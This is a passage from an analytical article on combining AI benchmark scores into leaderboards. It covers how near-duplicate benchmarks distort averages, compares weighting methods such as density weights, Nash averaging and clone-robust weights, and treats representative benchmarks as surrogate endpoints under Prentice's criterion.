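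Sha and Zhao are partly right to conclude that first place is a weighting convention. The weights decide which of a small group of strong models wins, but only 23 models ever came first, and the original leader still beat 4,575 rivals in 62 percent of the main draws of weights. The result also provides little evidence about duplicates. Shifting weight from BBH to MMLU-Pro would barely affect the ranking, because the two order models almost identically. The ranking depends instead on the pair's total weight compared with that of benchmarks that order models differently, such as IFEval.

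They add that the choice of benchmarks matters more than the choice of weights. Their tests don't establish this, because they measure the effect of benchmark choice with tau and the effect of weights with changes in the top-ranked model. The two choices also overlap, since dropping a benchmark is the same as giving it a weight of zero.

### Why the winner can change when the ranking barely does

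A tau of 0.946 means that the two rankings order 2.7 percent of pairs differently. With 4,576 models there are about 10.5 million pairs, so roughly 283,000 of them change order. Moving the old leader from first to fourth place reverses only three pairs, which by itself would leave tau at 0.999999.

The same arithmetic makes the 1,477 models less surprising. Each model belongs to 4,575 pairs, and 2.7 percent of those is about 124. If most of a model's reversals go in the same direction, it moves by about 100 places, which is only about 2 percent of the list. *AI Cartography* (2026) also points out that many entries on this kind of leaderboard are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. Versions of the same base model often have similar scores, so a small change in one model's average can move it past many others.

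How far an average moves is easy to work out. Let $A$ be a model's average over six benchmarks and $m$ its score on the one that is dropped. The new average is

$$\frac{6A-m}{5} = A + \frac{A-m}{5}$$

Suppose one model scored 5 points above its own average on MMLU-Pro and another scored 5 points below. The first loses a point and the second gains one, so the second overtakes the first if it was less than 2 points behind. A shift this small rarely changes the order of two models chosen at random from the list, but it can easily change the order of the top few.

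Even on a single benchmark, scores often can't settle which model ranks first. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimated how much ranks on SWE-bench Verified depend on which tasks the benchmark contains. It placed thirteen models in the leading tier because each model's 80 percent interval included sixth place. For the two models tied at ninth and tenth, the interval ran from 5th to 21st place. An average can therefore be reliable for separating strong models from weak ones but not for identifying the best. *Position* (2026), a paper about claims that a model is the state of the art, similarly accepts mean scores as a way to help identify good models, but not as justification for claims of superiority.

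### How well one average can represent two benchmarks

Removing duplicates doesn't make an average a good summary of everything in it. Sha and Zhao derived a limit on how closely a composite score can follow two benchmarks at once. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be scores on the two benchmarks, each rescaled to a variance of 1, with a correlation of $\rho$. Their sum $c = s_1+s_2$ has a variance of $2+2\rho$ and a covariance of $1+\rho$ with each of them. Its correlation with either one is therefore

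$$\frac{1+\rho}{\sqrt{2+2\rho}} = \sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}$$

Giving $s_1$ more weight raises the composite's correlation with $s_1$ and lowers its correlation with $s_2$, so no other weights can raise both correlations above this value. Adding more benchmarks to the composite can't do so either.

For BBH and MMLU-Pro, with $\rho = 0.96$, the ceiling is $\sqrt{0.98} = 0.99$, so the average represents both almost perfectly. For MATH and MuSR in the subset of 188 models, where $\rho = -0.64$, the ceiling is $\sqrt{0.18} = 0.42$. An average of those two represents both poorly, and unequal weights can make it represent only one of them well. If MATH has twice the weight of MuSR, the composite correlates with MATH at 0.87 and with MuSR at −0.18, so models with a higher composite score tend to be slightly worse at MuSR. On the full leaderboard, where MATH and MuSR correlate at about +0.5, the ceiling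 is 0.87. These results are approximate because the formula is for Pearson's $r$ and these are rank correlations.

The same algebra shows how duplicates make an average reflect them more than other tests. Suppose two tests correlate at 0.96 with each other and at 0.3 with a third. Their equal-weight average, taken over all three tests, correlates at 0.91 with each duplicate but only at 0.65 with the third test. If the duplicates are first merged into one column with the same spread as the third test, the average correlates at about 0.8 with all three.

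### Counting wins on related tests

Counting how many tests each model wins has the same weakness as averaging. If scores on five tests were unrelated, one of two randomly chosen models would win all five about one time in 16. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.5 and scores are normally distributed, this happens a third of the time. For example, the model that wins on BBH also wins on MMLU-Pro in about 91 percent of cases, so the second win adds little information.

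Averaging several scores reduces their errors only to the extent that the errors are independent. Take $k$ scores, each with a variance of 1, in which every pair has a correlation of $\rho$. Their sum has a variance of $k + k(k-1)\rho$, and dividing by $k^2$ gives the variance of the average:

$$\frac{1+(k-1)\rho}{k}$$

Suppose a mathematics test's estimate of a model's general reasoning ability is typically off by 5 points, because some models are unusually good or bad at mathematics. Averaging five tests with independent errors of that size would reduce the typical error to 2.2 points. But five mathematics tests mostly err in the same direction for the same model. If their errors correlate at 0.8, the variance of the average is $(1+3.2)/5 = 0.84$ of a single test's, and the typical error is still 4.6 points. Averaging a hundred such tests would only reduce it to about 4.5. The five tests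 therefore reduce the error about as much as 1.2 independent tests would.

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between errors, which is usually lower than the correlation between scores because scores also agree when some models really are better at reasoning. In the physical-AI audit, the two pointing benchmarks still have a correlation of 0.80 after adjusting for general ability, which is a closer estimate of $\rho$. At that value, the two count as about 1.1 independent tests of general ability.

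If the two mathematics tests have different questions, luck in the choice of questions is mostly independent between them. A second win therefore makes it more likely that the model is better at that kind of mathematics, though it is weak evidence about reasoning in general.

### Choosing which near-duplicates to report

Unlike in the cases above, the suite often differs between models because developers decide which results to publish. *GardenBench* (2026) notes that they can report the benchmarks on which their models do well and not disclose weaker results.

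A developer can raise its model's average by reporting several versions of a test the model does well on. Suppose someone averages whatever scores each developer publishes. Model X's developer reports five mathematics tests at 80 and one writing test at 60, while model Y's developer reports five writing tests at 78 and one mathematics test at 70. Both models average 76.7. Every score is accurate, but each developer has in effect chosen how much each capability counts toward its own model's average.

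Reports on robotics models contain repeats of this kind. According to *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy*, Google's report on Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 includes four pointing tests, and the model was among those that dropped furthest when the audit merged two pointing benchmarks. Pointing is useful for a robot, and several tests measure it more precisely than one, so the repeats don't show that Google meant to inflate the model's standing.

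Benchmarks for general-purpose models include near-duplicates too. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) collected the benchmark tables from five developers' release reports and merged different years of the AIME mathematics competition into one family. Testing a model on several years makes sense because each year has only 30 problems. For a model that solves 80 percent of them, using three years instead of one reduces the standard error from 7.3 to 4.2 percentage points. But it is better to treat the three scores as one result on 90 problems than as three separate successes.

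A developer can also run several near-duplicate tests and publish only its best result. Suppose it runs five mathematics tests on which models' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. If the tests correlate at 0.73, the model's best result will on average be 9 points better, relative to other models, than its typical result on the five. At a correlation of 0.96, the gain is only 3.5 points. Close duplicates therefore leave less room for this selection, but they also make it harder to notice, because the report still contains a mathematics score.

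Choosing which tests to report can change which method looks best even when the tests are more varied, as a study outside language models shows. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (Roque, Soares and colleagues, 2024) compared 13 methods of predicting future values, such as sales, on 13 datasets. Choosing four datasets to suit the method could make 46 percent of the methods look like the best and put 77 percent in the top three. Using six datasets instead of three cut the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40 percent. These percentages may not carry over to language models, whose benchmarks may agree more or less than these datasets do.

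It is less clear how often AI developers select results this way. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found no significant evidence that they optimise for particular benchmarks or report them strategically. However, such data can't include unpublished scores, so selective reporting could be common without showing up. If an outside evaluator runs the same benchmarks on every model, developers no longer choose which results are included, but a duplicate in the suite still counts twice.

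## Keeping related benchmarks and giving each less weight

An evaluator can keep all the results from related benchmarks and limit how much they count together, so that near-duplicates don't count twice. Deciding which results to collect is separate from deciding how much weight each one gets. Dropping a benchmark also prevents double counting, but it loses whatever that benchmark's own questions would have added.

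Dropping a benchmark can lose useful information even when it overlaps with others. A test that is too easy for the leading models, for example, can still separate weaker ones. The ranking also depends on which benchmarks remain. The best set of four benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard nearly reproduced the full ranking, but the worst set that Sha and Zhao tried reversed the order of about 12 percent of model pairs (a Kendall's tau of 0.764).

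### From descriptions to weights

Lin and Lin developed Balance of Benchmarks, a method that keeps every benchmark. They tested it on their table of developers' published scores, in which only about a tenth of the cells are filled.

The method first puts easy and hard benchmarks on one scale. Each model has a general level $\theta$, where 0 is average and the standard deviation is 1. Each benchmark $i$ has a response curve, which gives the score to expect from a model at any level:

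$$f_i(\theta) = \Phi(a_i(\theta - b_i))$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The difficulty $b_i$ is the level at which the expected score is 50 percent, and $a_i$ sets how steeply the curve rises. If an easy test has $b=-1$ and a hard one has $b=1$, both with $a=1$, an average model should score 84 percent on the easy test and 16 percent on the hard one. These two scores therefore indicate the same level, which matters when one developer reports only the easy test's score and another reports only the hard one's.

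A computer alternates between fitting the curves and fitting the models' levels, for six rounds. A model's level is the value of $\theta$ that brings its expected scores closest to its actual scores, with some benchmarks weighted more heavily than others.

Those weights come from short written descriptions of the benchmarks. A language model converts each description into a list of numbers, and the angle between two lists serves as the distance $d$ between two benchmarks. Their similarity is $k(d) = e^{-d^2/(2h^2)}$, which is 1 for identical descriptions and falls towards 0 as they diverge. The constant $h$ is a quarter of the median distance, so only quite close neighbours have much similarity. Adding up a benchmark's similarities to all the benchmarks, including itself, gives its local density. Its weight is one divided by that density:

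$$u_i = \frac{1}{\sum_j k(d_{ij})}$$

Suppose a suite has two exact copies of a maths test and one writing test unlike either. Each copy has a similarity of 1 to itself and 1 to the other copy, so its density is 2 and its weight is 1/2. The writing test has a density of 1 and a weight of 1. In the earlier example, where model X was better at maths and model Y at writing, averaging with these weights gives X 70 points and Y 74, the same as merging the two maths tests.

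The weights fall gradually as similarity rises, so there is no need to set a cutoff for when two benchmarks count as duplicates. If two benchmarks have a similarity of 0.5, each has a density of 1.5 and a weight of 2/3, so together they count as one and a third benchmarks. The 148 benchmarks in the collection count as about 104 isolated ones.

### What the extra benchmarks add

Lin and Lin tested whether keeping more benchmarks helps by comparing the full collection with ten benchmarks from an older version of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. They withheld whole families of benchmarks with shared sources, estimated the models' levels from the rest, and checked how well those levels ranked the models on the withheld benchmarks. Both suites covered the same models. For models with scores on at least three of the ten benchmarks, the average Spearman's rho rose from 0.804 with the ten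 to 0.839 with the full collection, a gain of 0.035 (95 percent interval 0.018 to 0.052).

The density weights didn't cause this gain, because rho rose from 0.804 to 0.840 with the same curves and equal weights. This is expected, since many different weightings produce nearly the same ranking when benchmarks mostly correlate positively. The reason to use density weights is to protect against duplicates, not to improve prediction.

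The gain is also smaller than it looks. A plain average of standardised scores on the curated suite already reached 0.819. Inconsistent test settings were a problem too. After Lin and Lin removed 38 benchmarks with uncertain versions or settings, the curated suite had only five left, yet its rho on 66 withheld benchmarks rose from 0.743 to 0.791. The full collection had scored 0.794 before the clean-up. It improved to 0.815 afterwards, but its remaining lead wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Consistent settings may therefore help about as much as a hundred extra benchmarks.

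Adding tests helps less as a suite grows. On 143 tasks from BIG-bench, an older collection, rho was 0.083 higher with the full pool than with ten tasks, but only 0.019 higher than with 50. Among recent models with similar overall results, levels based on four benchmarks predicted which of two models would score higher on another benchmark 68.6 percent of the time. With eight benchmarks, this rose to 71.1 percent using density weights and 70.6 percent using equal weights.

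### Copies and missing scores

Density weights make a clearer difference when a suite contains copies. In Lin and Lin's copying test, plain averaging moved models by 5.9 places. Response curves with equal weights reduced the movement to 1.95 places, and density weights reduced it further to 0.63, so most of the improvement came from the curves. Rewording the copies' descriptions raised the movement under density weights to 0.96 places. Even with exact copies, individual models could still move by up to 44 places.

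These tests assume that every model with a score on the original also has scores on the copies, but developers publish scores for different selections of benchmarks. Suppose a suite contains an original and four copies, each with a weight of 1/5. The benchmark counts in full for a model with all five scores, but for a model with only the original score it counts for a fifth of what it should, because the weight was reduced to account for copies on which the model has no scores.

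If only some models have a score on a copy of a benchmark, no fixed weights can keep the copy and make the benchmark count equally for every model. Suppose the original has weight $a$ and the copy has weight $b$. The benchmark then counts for $a+b$ in the rating of a model with both scores, and for $a$ in the rating of a model with only the original score. These are equal only if $b=0$, which means dropping the copy. Missing scores are common in the collection. Typically, only 36 percent of the models with a score on a given benchmark also have a score on the benchmark with the most similar description.

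The solution is to calculate the density separately for each model, using only the benchmarks it has scores on. The original benchmark then gets a weight of 1 for a model scored only on that one, and each of the five gets 1/5 for a model scored on all of them. The table shows the average number of places models moved under each rule.

| Models with the original score that also have the copies | Equal weights | One density weight per benchmark | Density calculated per model |
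|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.95 | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| 75% | 1.61 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 1.20 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| 25% | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.15 |

When only a quarter of the models had the copies, fixed density weights did slightly worse than equal weights. The per-model rule did better than equal weights in all 88 scenarios and predicted withheld benchmarks about as well as equal weights did. Lin and Lin devised the rule after seeing the reversal, and most of the evidence for it comes from artificial copies.

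### Letting the scores set the weights

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) proposed Nash averaging, which needs no descriptions, in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*. It treats evaluation as a two-player game. One player picks a model and wants a high score, and the other picks a test and wants a low one. Each can choose at random, in any proportions. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only its own proportions. The test player's equilibrium proportions become the weights, and a model's rating is its weighted average score.

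In the earlier example with only one maths test, X scores 80 points in maths and 60 in writing, while Y scores 70 and 78. If the test player picks maths with probability $q$, X averages $60+20q$ and Y averages $78-8q$. The model player would choose the model with the higher average, so the test player does best by making the averages equal, at $q = 18/28 \approx 0.64$. Both models then have a rating of 72.9.

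Adding an exact copy of the maths test gives the test player no new way to lower the score, because picking the copy has the same effect as picking the original. The test player can divide the 64 percent between the two in any proportion. Balduzzi and colleagues always choose the most even equilibrium, which gives each 32 percent. Writing stays at 36 percent, and both ratings stay at 72.9.

The example also shows a drawback of the method, which gives the same rating to every model that the model player uses at equilibrium. X and Y therefore tie, even though Y has the higher average over maths and writing. When Balduzzi and colleagues applied the method to 20 agents, one of them a human player, on 54 Atari games, the human tied for first with the best programs. They suggested that the usual set of games favours the skills programs have. The tie shows that on some mix of games no program beats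 the human, but it doesn't show that this mix is a fair test.

The test player also favors hard tests, including faulty ones. If every model scored zero on a broken test, the test player would pick it every time and all the models would tie at zero. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) adds that the ratings may depend on just a few tasks even when many are available. Because the method ignores copies, an evaluator can't make a task count more by repeating it, and the method offers no other way to mark a task as important.

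*Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) used equilibrium ratings of this kind and found that a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro stayed in first place even with up to 500 redundant prompts added to hurt its ranking. However, the ratings depended heavily on a small subset of prompts that separate the leading models.

Near-copies are harder to handle than exact ones. Suppose Y scores 69.9 on the second maths test instead of 70. The test player now gets a slightly lower score from the second test, so it puts the whole 64 percent there and none on the first. If Y scores 70.1, the first test gets the whole 64 percent instead. The ratings hardly change, but a tenth of a point determines which test the method ignores. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that equilibria can jump like this.

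### Weights that change smoothly

Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, start from the properties that a good set of weights should have. The evaluator first supplies a distance between every two benchmarks. The weights must then meet five requirements:

- Every benchmark gets some weight.
- Benchmarks in symmetrical positions get equal weights, so if all are equally far apart, all count the same.
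- Two nearly identical benchmarks get nearly equal weights.
- A small change to a benchmark, such as a few new questions, changes the weights only slightly.
- Adding a near-copy barely affects benchmarks beyond a set distance.

Under the last requirement, adding near-copies of a chemistry test can reduce the weight of other chemistry tests, and perhaps of a biology test, but not of a law test. Berriaud and Wattenhofer also considered requiring each group of near-copies to keep the same total weight as a single test. They rejected this because, combined with symmetry, it can require very different weights for two almost identical tests.

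Their solution represents each benchmark as a point in space with a ball of fixed radius around it. A benchmark's weight is proportional to the volume of its ball, except that any overlap is split equally among the benchmarks whose balls contain it. For example, suppose two related benchmarks lie on a line at 0 and 0.5, an unrelated one lies at 10, and the radius is 1. The balls of the related benchmarks overlap over a length of 1.5, and each has a length of 0.5 to itself. Each related benchmark therefore gets $0.5 + 1.5/2 = 1.25$, while the unrelated one gets 2. Their shares of the total weight are 28, 28 and 44 percent. If the related benchmarks were at the same point, the shares would be 25, 25 and 50 percent, as with density weights.

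With many benchmarks, the balls can overlap in too many ways for an exact calculation, but sampling random locations gives a good estimate. A bigger restriction is that the proof covers only ordinary Euclidean distance. *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer, 2026) removes this restriction with a different method, designed mainly to stop floods of near-identical posts from dominating social media feeds. The method links every pair of items closer than some threshold, groups items that have exactly the same links (counting each item as linked to itself), and gives each group an equal share of the weight. It then averages the results over a range of thresholds. There is a fixed limit on the weight someone can gain by adding near-copies, however many they add.

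Lin and Lin included a version of this rule in their copying tests. When all the copied scores were present, models moved by 0.14 places, compared with 0.63 under fixed density weights. The difference is partly because copies also raise the density of nearby benchmarks, which lowers their weights. But when only a quarter of the models had copied scores, models moved by 0.65 places, almost as much as with equal weights. This rule also gives each benchmark one fixed weight, so missing scores cause the same problem.

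### When similar tests deserve more weight

Both similarity-based methods depend on accurate distances, and similar descriptions predict similar results poorly. Across 8,099 pairs of BIG-bench tasks, Lin and Lin found an association of 0.014 between the two (95 percent interval −0.028 to 0.061) after adjusting for models' general ability. BBH and MMLU-Pro could therefore keep nearly full weight if their descriptions differed enough, despite a rho of 0.96.

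The opposite error is to give too little weight to scores that differ in important ways. RULER tests how well models handle long texts and has a separate score for each of six text lengths. Because the descriptions of these scores are similar, the six together count as about 2.6 average benchmarks. But one model, Apertus-8B-Instruct, scored 91.2 percent at the shortest length and 61.4 percent on texts 16 times as long. Someone who works with long documents would want the second result to count in full.

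The wording of benchmark descriptions also affects the weights. Artificial Analysis had run 13 of the benchmarks itself, and Lin and Lin added its scores alongside the developers' own. Under equal weights, this raised the 13 benchmarks' share of the total from 33.8 to 44.1 percent. Under per-model density weights, the share rose to only 35.9 percent when both versions of a benchmark had the same description, but to 39.4 percent when the descriptions were written separately. Splitting the weight directly is safer when an evaluator knows that two columns come from the same benchmark.

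Distances based on scores would identify pairs such as BBH and MMLU-Pro as related, but they would change with the set of models and could group different skills together just because current models that have one tend to have the other. An evaluator could combine the two kinds of evidence, for example by reducing weights only when two benchmarks overlap in content and their scores still agree after adjusting for general ability.

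Extra measurements are still useful when related benchmarks share weight, because a near-copy with new questions reduces noise. In a simulation, Lin and Lin gave eight abilities equal weight and measured each with one 80-question test. Adding four new tests of one ability, without raising its total weight, reduced the mean squared error of the overall score by 10 percent. That ability had contributed an eighth of the error, and averaging five tests removed four-fifths of that. Adding exact copies of the original test instead did not reduce the error.

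The overall gain is small because seven abilities still had only one test each. The extra tests are much more useful to someone who cares mainly about the eighth, and similar tests may even deserve extra weight. Lin and Lin estimated 21 model configurations' accuracy on HMMT, a mathematics competition, from one set of answers to it and scores on four other benchmarks, two of which were also mathematics competitions. Equal weights gave a typical error of 8.8 points, while giving more weight to the benchmarks most like HMMT reduced it to 5.7. The size of the improvement is very uncertain with so few models, but it makes sense to give similar tests more weight when choosing a model for mathematics, even though giving them less weight suits a broad average.

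A simpler way to limit the influence of duplicates is to fix each subject's share in advance. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives 25 percent each to knowledge work, coding, science and a general category. In version 5.0 of the index, according to Raschka, coding consists of FrontierCode 2.0 at 15 percent and Terminal-Bench 4.0 at 10 percent. If the firm added a third coding test, all three would have to share the same 25 percent. Readers can see these weights and disagree with them, which is harder when the weights come from a language model's reading of descriptions or from the equilibrium of a game.

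Saisana and Tarantola (2002), writing about composite indicators in public policy, say that choosing and weighting the components takes judgement, and that this judgement should be transparent. A company that wants a model only for programming could reasonably judge differently from Artificial Analysis, by giving coding all the weight and keeping every coding benchmark it can afford to run.

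## When one benchmark can stand in for a capability

Weights only help with results that someone has already collected. Skipping a benchmark and relying on a representative is riskier, and a high correlation between the two isn't enough to justify it. The substitution is reasonable when all of these conditions hold:

- The evaluator wants to put models in order, not to find out how they fail.
- The two benchmarks agree about models similar to the ones under comparison.
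- The prediction error is small next to the difference that matters.
- Both benchmarks demand the same things of a model.
- The agreement survives changes in how developers train their models.
- Someone keeps checking the agreement on new models.

If a benchmark is meant to stand in for the capability itself, an evaluator cannot calculate its agreement with that capability or its prediction error. They have to judge from what the questions require and whether tests of the capability built in different ways give similar results.

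### Purpose and population

Even highly predictable benchmarks can be worth running. Zeng and Papailiopoulos point out that a run, unlike a predicted score, can show where a model fails, whether it may have seen the questions before, and how it copes with new kinds of data.

To rank models, an evaluator should measure how well the benchmarks agree among models about as strong as those being compared, because agreement can be much weaker within a narrow range of ability than across a whole leaderboard (range restriction). When the new models are stronger than any earlier ones, no such group exists yet. Kearns tested that situation with 4,395 models and 19 tasks from BBH. For each task, Kearns estimated the models' abilities from the other 18 tasks, fitted the relation between ability and score on that task using the lowest-scoring 80 percent of models, and used it to predict the scores of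 the top 20 percent.

The squared error was smaller for the top group on 13 of the 19 tasks. But it was ten times as large on Web of Lies, a puzzle about who is telling the truth, and more than three times as large on Temporal Sequences. So the relation among weaker models usually held for stronger ones, but on some tasks it failed badly.

### An error budget

Zeng and Papailiopoulos' BenchPress had a median error of 3.93 points with its five chosen benchmarks. If the errors are normally distributed around zero, half of them lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of zero, so their standard deviation is $3.93/0.6745 \approx 5.8$ points.

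Suppose BenchPress predicts the target scores of two models and puts one of them 3 points ahead. If the two errors are independent, the error in the difference has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2} \times 5.8 = 8.2$ points. The probability that the order is wrong is

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{3}{8.2}\right) = 0.36$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The predicted lead would have to be almost 14 points to bring this down to 5 percent. Running the target benchmark on one of the two models removes one of the errors, but a 3-point lead would still be wrong 30 percent of the time.

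Zeng and Papailiopoulos' ranking test gives a similar result. BenchPress correctly ordered 88.0 percent of pairs whose true scores were at least two points apart, and 92.1 percent of those at least five points apart. These figures and the number of pairs in each group imply that it misordered about 36 percent of the pairs between two and five points apart. The close match is partly luck, since the percentages are medians across benchmarks and the test hid scores differently.

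The calculation assumes normal errors, but BenchPress's errors have heavy tails, so very large errors are more common than in a normal distribution. The size of the errors also varies about fortyfold between the easiest and hardest models to predict. The table shows how much this could matter. Its heavy-tailed column uses a Laplace distribution with the same median error of 3.93 points.

| Predicted lead | Wrong order, normal errors | Wrong order, heavy-tailed errors | Wrong order, normal errors correlated at 0.8 |
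|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 36% | 37% | 21% |
| 5 points | 27% | 30% | 9% |
| 10 points | 11% | 16% | 0.3% |
| 20 points | 0.8% | 4% | below 0.1% |

Heavy tails matter for large leads but make almost no difference to a 3-point lead, which is unreliable anyway. A 20-point lead looks nearly certain under a normal distribution, but the risk that it is misleading is about five times as high under a heavy-tailed one.

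The last column shows the effect of shared errors. If BenchPress overestimates two models by about the same amount, as is likely for two versions of the same model, the errors mostly cancel in the comparison. Errors can also go in opposite directions, for example when one model has had much more training on the target's kind of task than the other. With a correlation of −0.5 between the errors, the risk for a 3-point lead rises to 38 percent.

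The error allowed for when predicting a new model's scores should be at least 4.83 points, the median error in the test on newer models with five known scores. With an error that size, the risk of getting a 3-point lead backwards is 38 percent. BenchPress also gives a 90 percent prediction interval for each score, which is a better guide for a particular model than any overall median.

Better prediction can't remove all of the error. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that a score can change by 1 to 3 points when someone repeats the same test, and by more than 5 points under different testing software. When two models are only 3 points apart, even their published scores may not show which is better.

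### Prentice's criterion

A representative benchmark plays the same role as a surrogate endpoint in medicine, which is a measure researchers use when the outcome they care about would take too long to observe. A trial of a heart drug might need years to show whether it prevents deaths, so researchers may measure blood pressure instead.

A surrogate can predict the outcome well among patients and still mislead in a trial about which treatment is better. Frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are a warning sign for sudden death, and in the 1980s doctors hoped that suppressing them would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this by giving patients either a suppressing drug or a placebo. According to *Flecainide in Ventricular Arrhythmias*, 1,498 patients were in the part of the trial that tested encainide and flecainide. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports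 that the drugs suppressed the extra beats, but an interim analysis in 1989 found higher mortality among patients taking them than among those on placebo.

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict definition in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). A test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. The central requirement is that, once the surrogate is known, the treatment gives no further information about the outcome. Prentice wrote this in terms of the rate at which patients reach the outcome over time, as *Informed decision-making* explains. In a simpler form, with $T$ for the outcome, $S$ for the surrogate and $Z$ for the treatment, it is

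$$P(T \mid S, Z) = P(T \mid S)$$

The heart drugs did not meet this condition. Among patients with equally few extra beats, those who had taken the drugs had a different risk from those who hadn't.

For benchmarks, $T$ is the target score, $S$ is the representative score, and $Z$ is the developer or the training method. The criterion then requires that, among models with the same representative score, knowing who trained a model or how doesn't improve the prediction of its target score. One way to check this is to fit

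$$T = a + bS + cZ + \text{error}$$

where $Z$ is 1 for one developer's models and 0 for another's. The criterion requires $c$ to be zero. If $c$ is 6, the first developer's models score 6 points higher on the target than the second's at the same representative score.

Unless the estimate is precise, failing to find an effect is weak evidence that there is none. Suppose an evaluator has ten models from each developer, with similar representative scores in both groups. If the benchmarks correlate at 0.96 and scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95 percent margin of error on $c$ is about 4 points. At a correlation of 0.73, it is almost 10 points, so the two developers could differ considerably without the test detecting it.

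Noise in the representative benchmark can also produce a developer effect, even when both benchmarks test exactly the same skill. Suppose developer A's models are on average 10 points better than developer B's, and the representative has a reliability of 0.73 among each developer's models, as a 30-question test might. If a model from A and a model from B get the same score, A's was probably somewhat unlucky and B's somewhat lucky. A's model will then score $(1-0.73) \times 10 = 2.7$ points higher on the target benchmark, on average. A longer representative benchmark would remove most of this difference.

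#### Agreement among models and agreement about changes

*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* quotes a well-known warning that "a correlate does not a surrogate make". It reports that people with better values on a proposed surrogate often have better outcomes, but that it is rarer for a treatment that improves the surrogate to improve the outcome as well.

A score matrix can show that models with high scores on one benchmark tend to score high on another, but it gives little evidence of whether a particular change in training raises both scores. A developer can test that by training the same model with and without the change and running both benchmarks on each version. In the experiment with Chatbot Arena data, this comparison showed a large gain on ArenaHard and none on MMLU.

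A benchmark that can stand in for a capability under one kind of change to a model may not do so under another. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events in trials* makes the same point about medical markers, which may meet the criteria for a surrogate for one intervention but not for others. A representative benchmark might correctly show the effect of making a model larger but not of adding thousands of exam questions to its training data.

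Few benchmarks are likely to meet the criterion exactly. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it a very high and probably unrealistic standard, and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* considers it conceptually important but of limited practical use. An evaluator can instead ask whether $c$ is small compared with the difference that matters. For example, a developer effect of 1 point matters little when the models are 15 points apart.

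#### Does the developer's name help?

Zeng and Papailiopoulos ran a relevant experiment for a different purpose. They asked GPT-5.5 to predict hidden benchmark scores from the scores of five similar models. With the model and benchmark names removed, its median error was 4.70 points, about the same as BenchPress's 4.63. With the real names, the error was 3.50, so the names provided information that the scores did not. However, GPT-5.5 may have memorized some of the published results, so the improvement isn't clean evidence of a developer effect.

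In another of their tests, by contrast, removing all other models by the same developer from the data didn't significantly raise BenchPress's errors at their threshold of 0.01. The result was close to that threshold for percentage errors ($p = 0.011$) and further from it for errors in points ($p = 0.094$). This test also can't rule out a developer effect, because it shows only whether BenchPress uses a developer's other models.

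### Epoch AI's second component

*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* provides more direct evidence of a developer effect. In it, Epoch AI examined what remains after removing the general factor. It used benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, taking each model's best result across reasoning settings. It filled in missing scores from the five nearest neighbours in the data, then calculated principal components.

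The first component explained about half the variance, and all the weights Epoch AI lists for it are positive. The second, which Epoch AI named "Claudiness", had positive weights on tests of operating a computer or doing office tasks (OSWorld, OSUniverse and The Agent Company). It had negative weights on video questions, visual puzzles and the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The five models with the highest values on the second component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5 and o4-mini.

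The component is weak, and was only "borderline significant" when compared with components from random data of the same shape. Epoch AI recognised the pattern only after seeing the results. Filling gaps from similar models may also have strengthened the pattern, since it tends to make related models look more alike than they are.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos' larger collection provides some support. Four of the five models with the highest values on their second factor are also versions of Claude. Only 11 of their 84 models come from Anthropic, so the chance of drawing four or more of them in a random five is less than one in a thousand. The two studies probably share many published scores, and their second components aren't identical. Zeng and Papailiopoulos' has coding and long documents at the Claude end and web search at the other, but difficult mathematics is at the opposite end from Claude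 in both studies.

If the pattern is real, a general index fails Prentice's criterion for some targets. Suppose an index predicts mathematics scores that are 3 points too high for one developer's models and 3 points too low for another's. When the index predicts a 3-point lead for the first developer, its models would actually trail by 3 points on average. Comparisons between two models from the same developer wouldn't have this problem, because both predictions would be off by the same amount. The Claude models at the top of both lists date from 2024 and 2025, so the direction of the bias may have changed since then.

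Epoch AI also notes on its index page that there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise more aggressively for benchmarks, so the index may understate the gap between open and proprietary models. Epoch AI now also calculates separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a general index of 155 can have a mathematics index of 160, and the mathematics index is more relevant to someone choosing a model for mathematics.

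#### One ability or many investments

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor, which would produce much the same score matrices. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well models do on unrelated tasks, and developers can only improve performance on all of them together. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers pay to improve each one.

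Representative benchmarks are more dependable in the deep world, where the agreement between benchmarks should survive most changes in training. In the contingent world, it lasts only while every developer keeps investing in all the abilities at similar rates. Epoch AI considers the Claude pattern weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on agentic coding didn't also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. It suggests testing models on something unusual that none of them has trained on and checking whether the results follow the general factor. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what the models have trained on.

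### Do the two tests demand the same things?

Researchers can try to infer what a benchmark measures from the pattern of scores, or they can examine its questions. Kearns compares two statistical models that take the first approach. Latent-factor models come from psychology and treat a model's scores $x$ as

$$x = Lf + e$$

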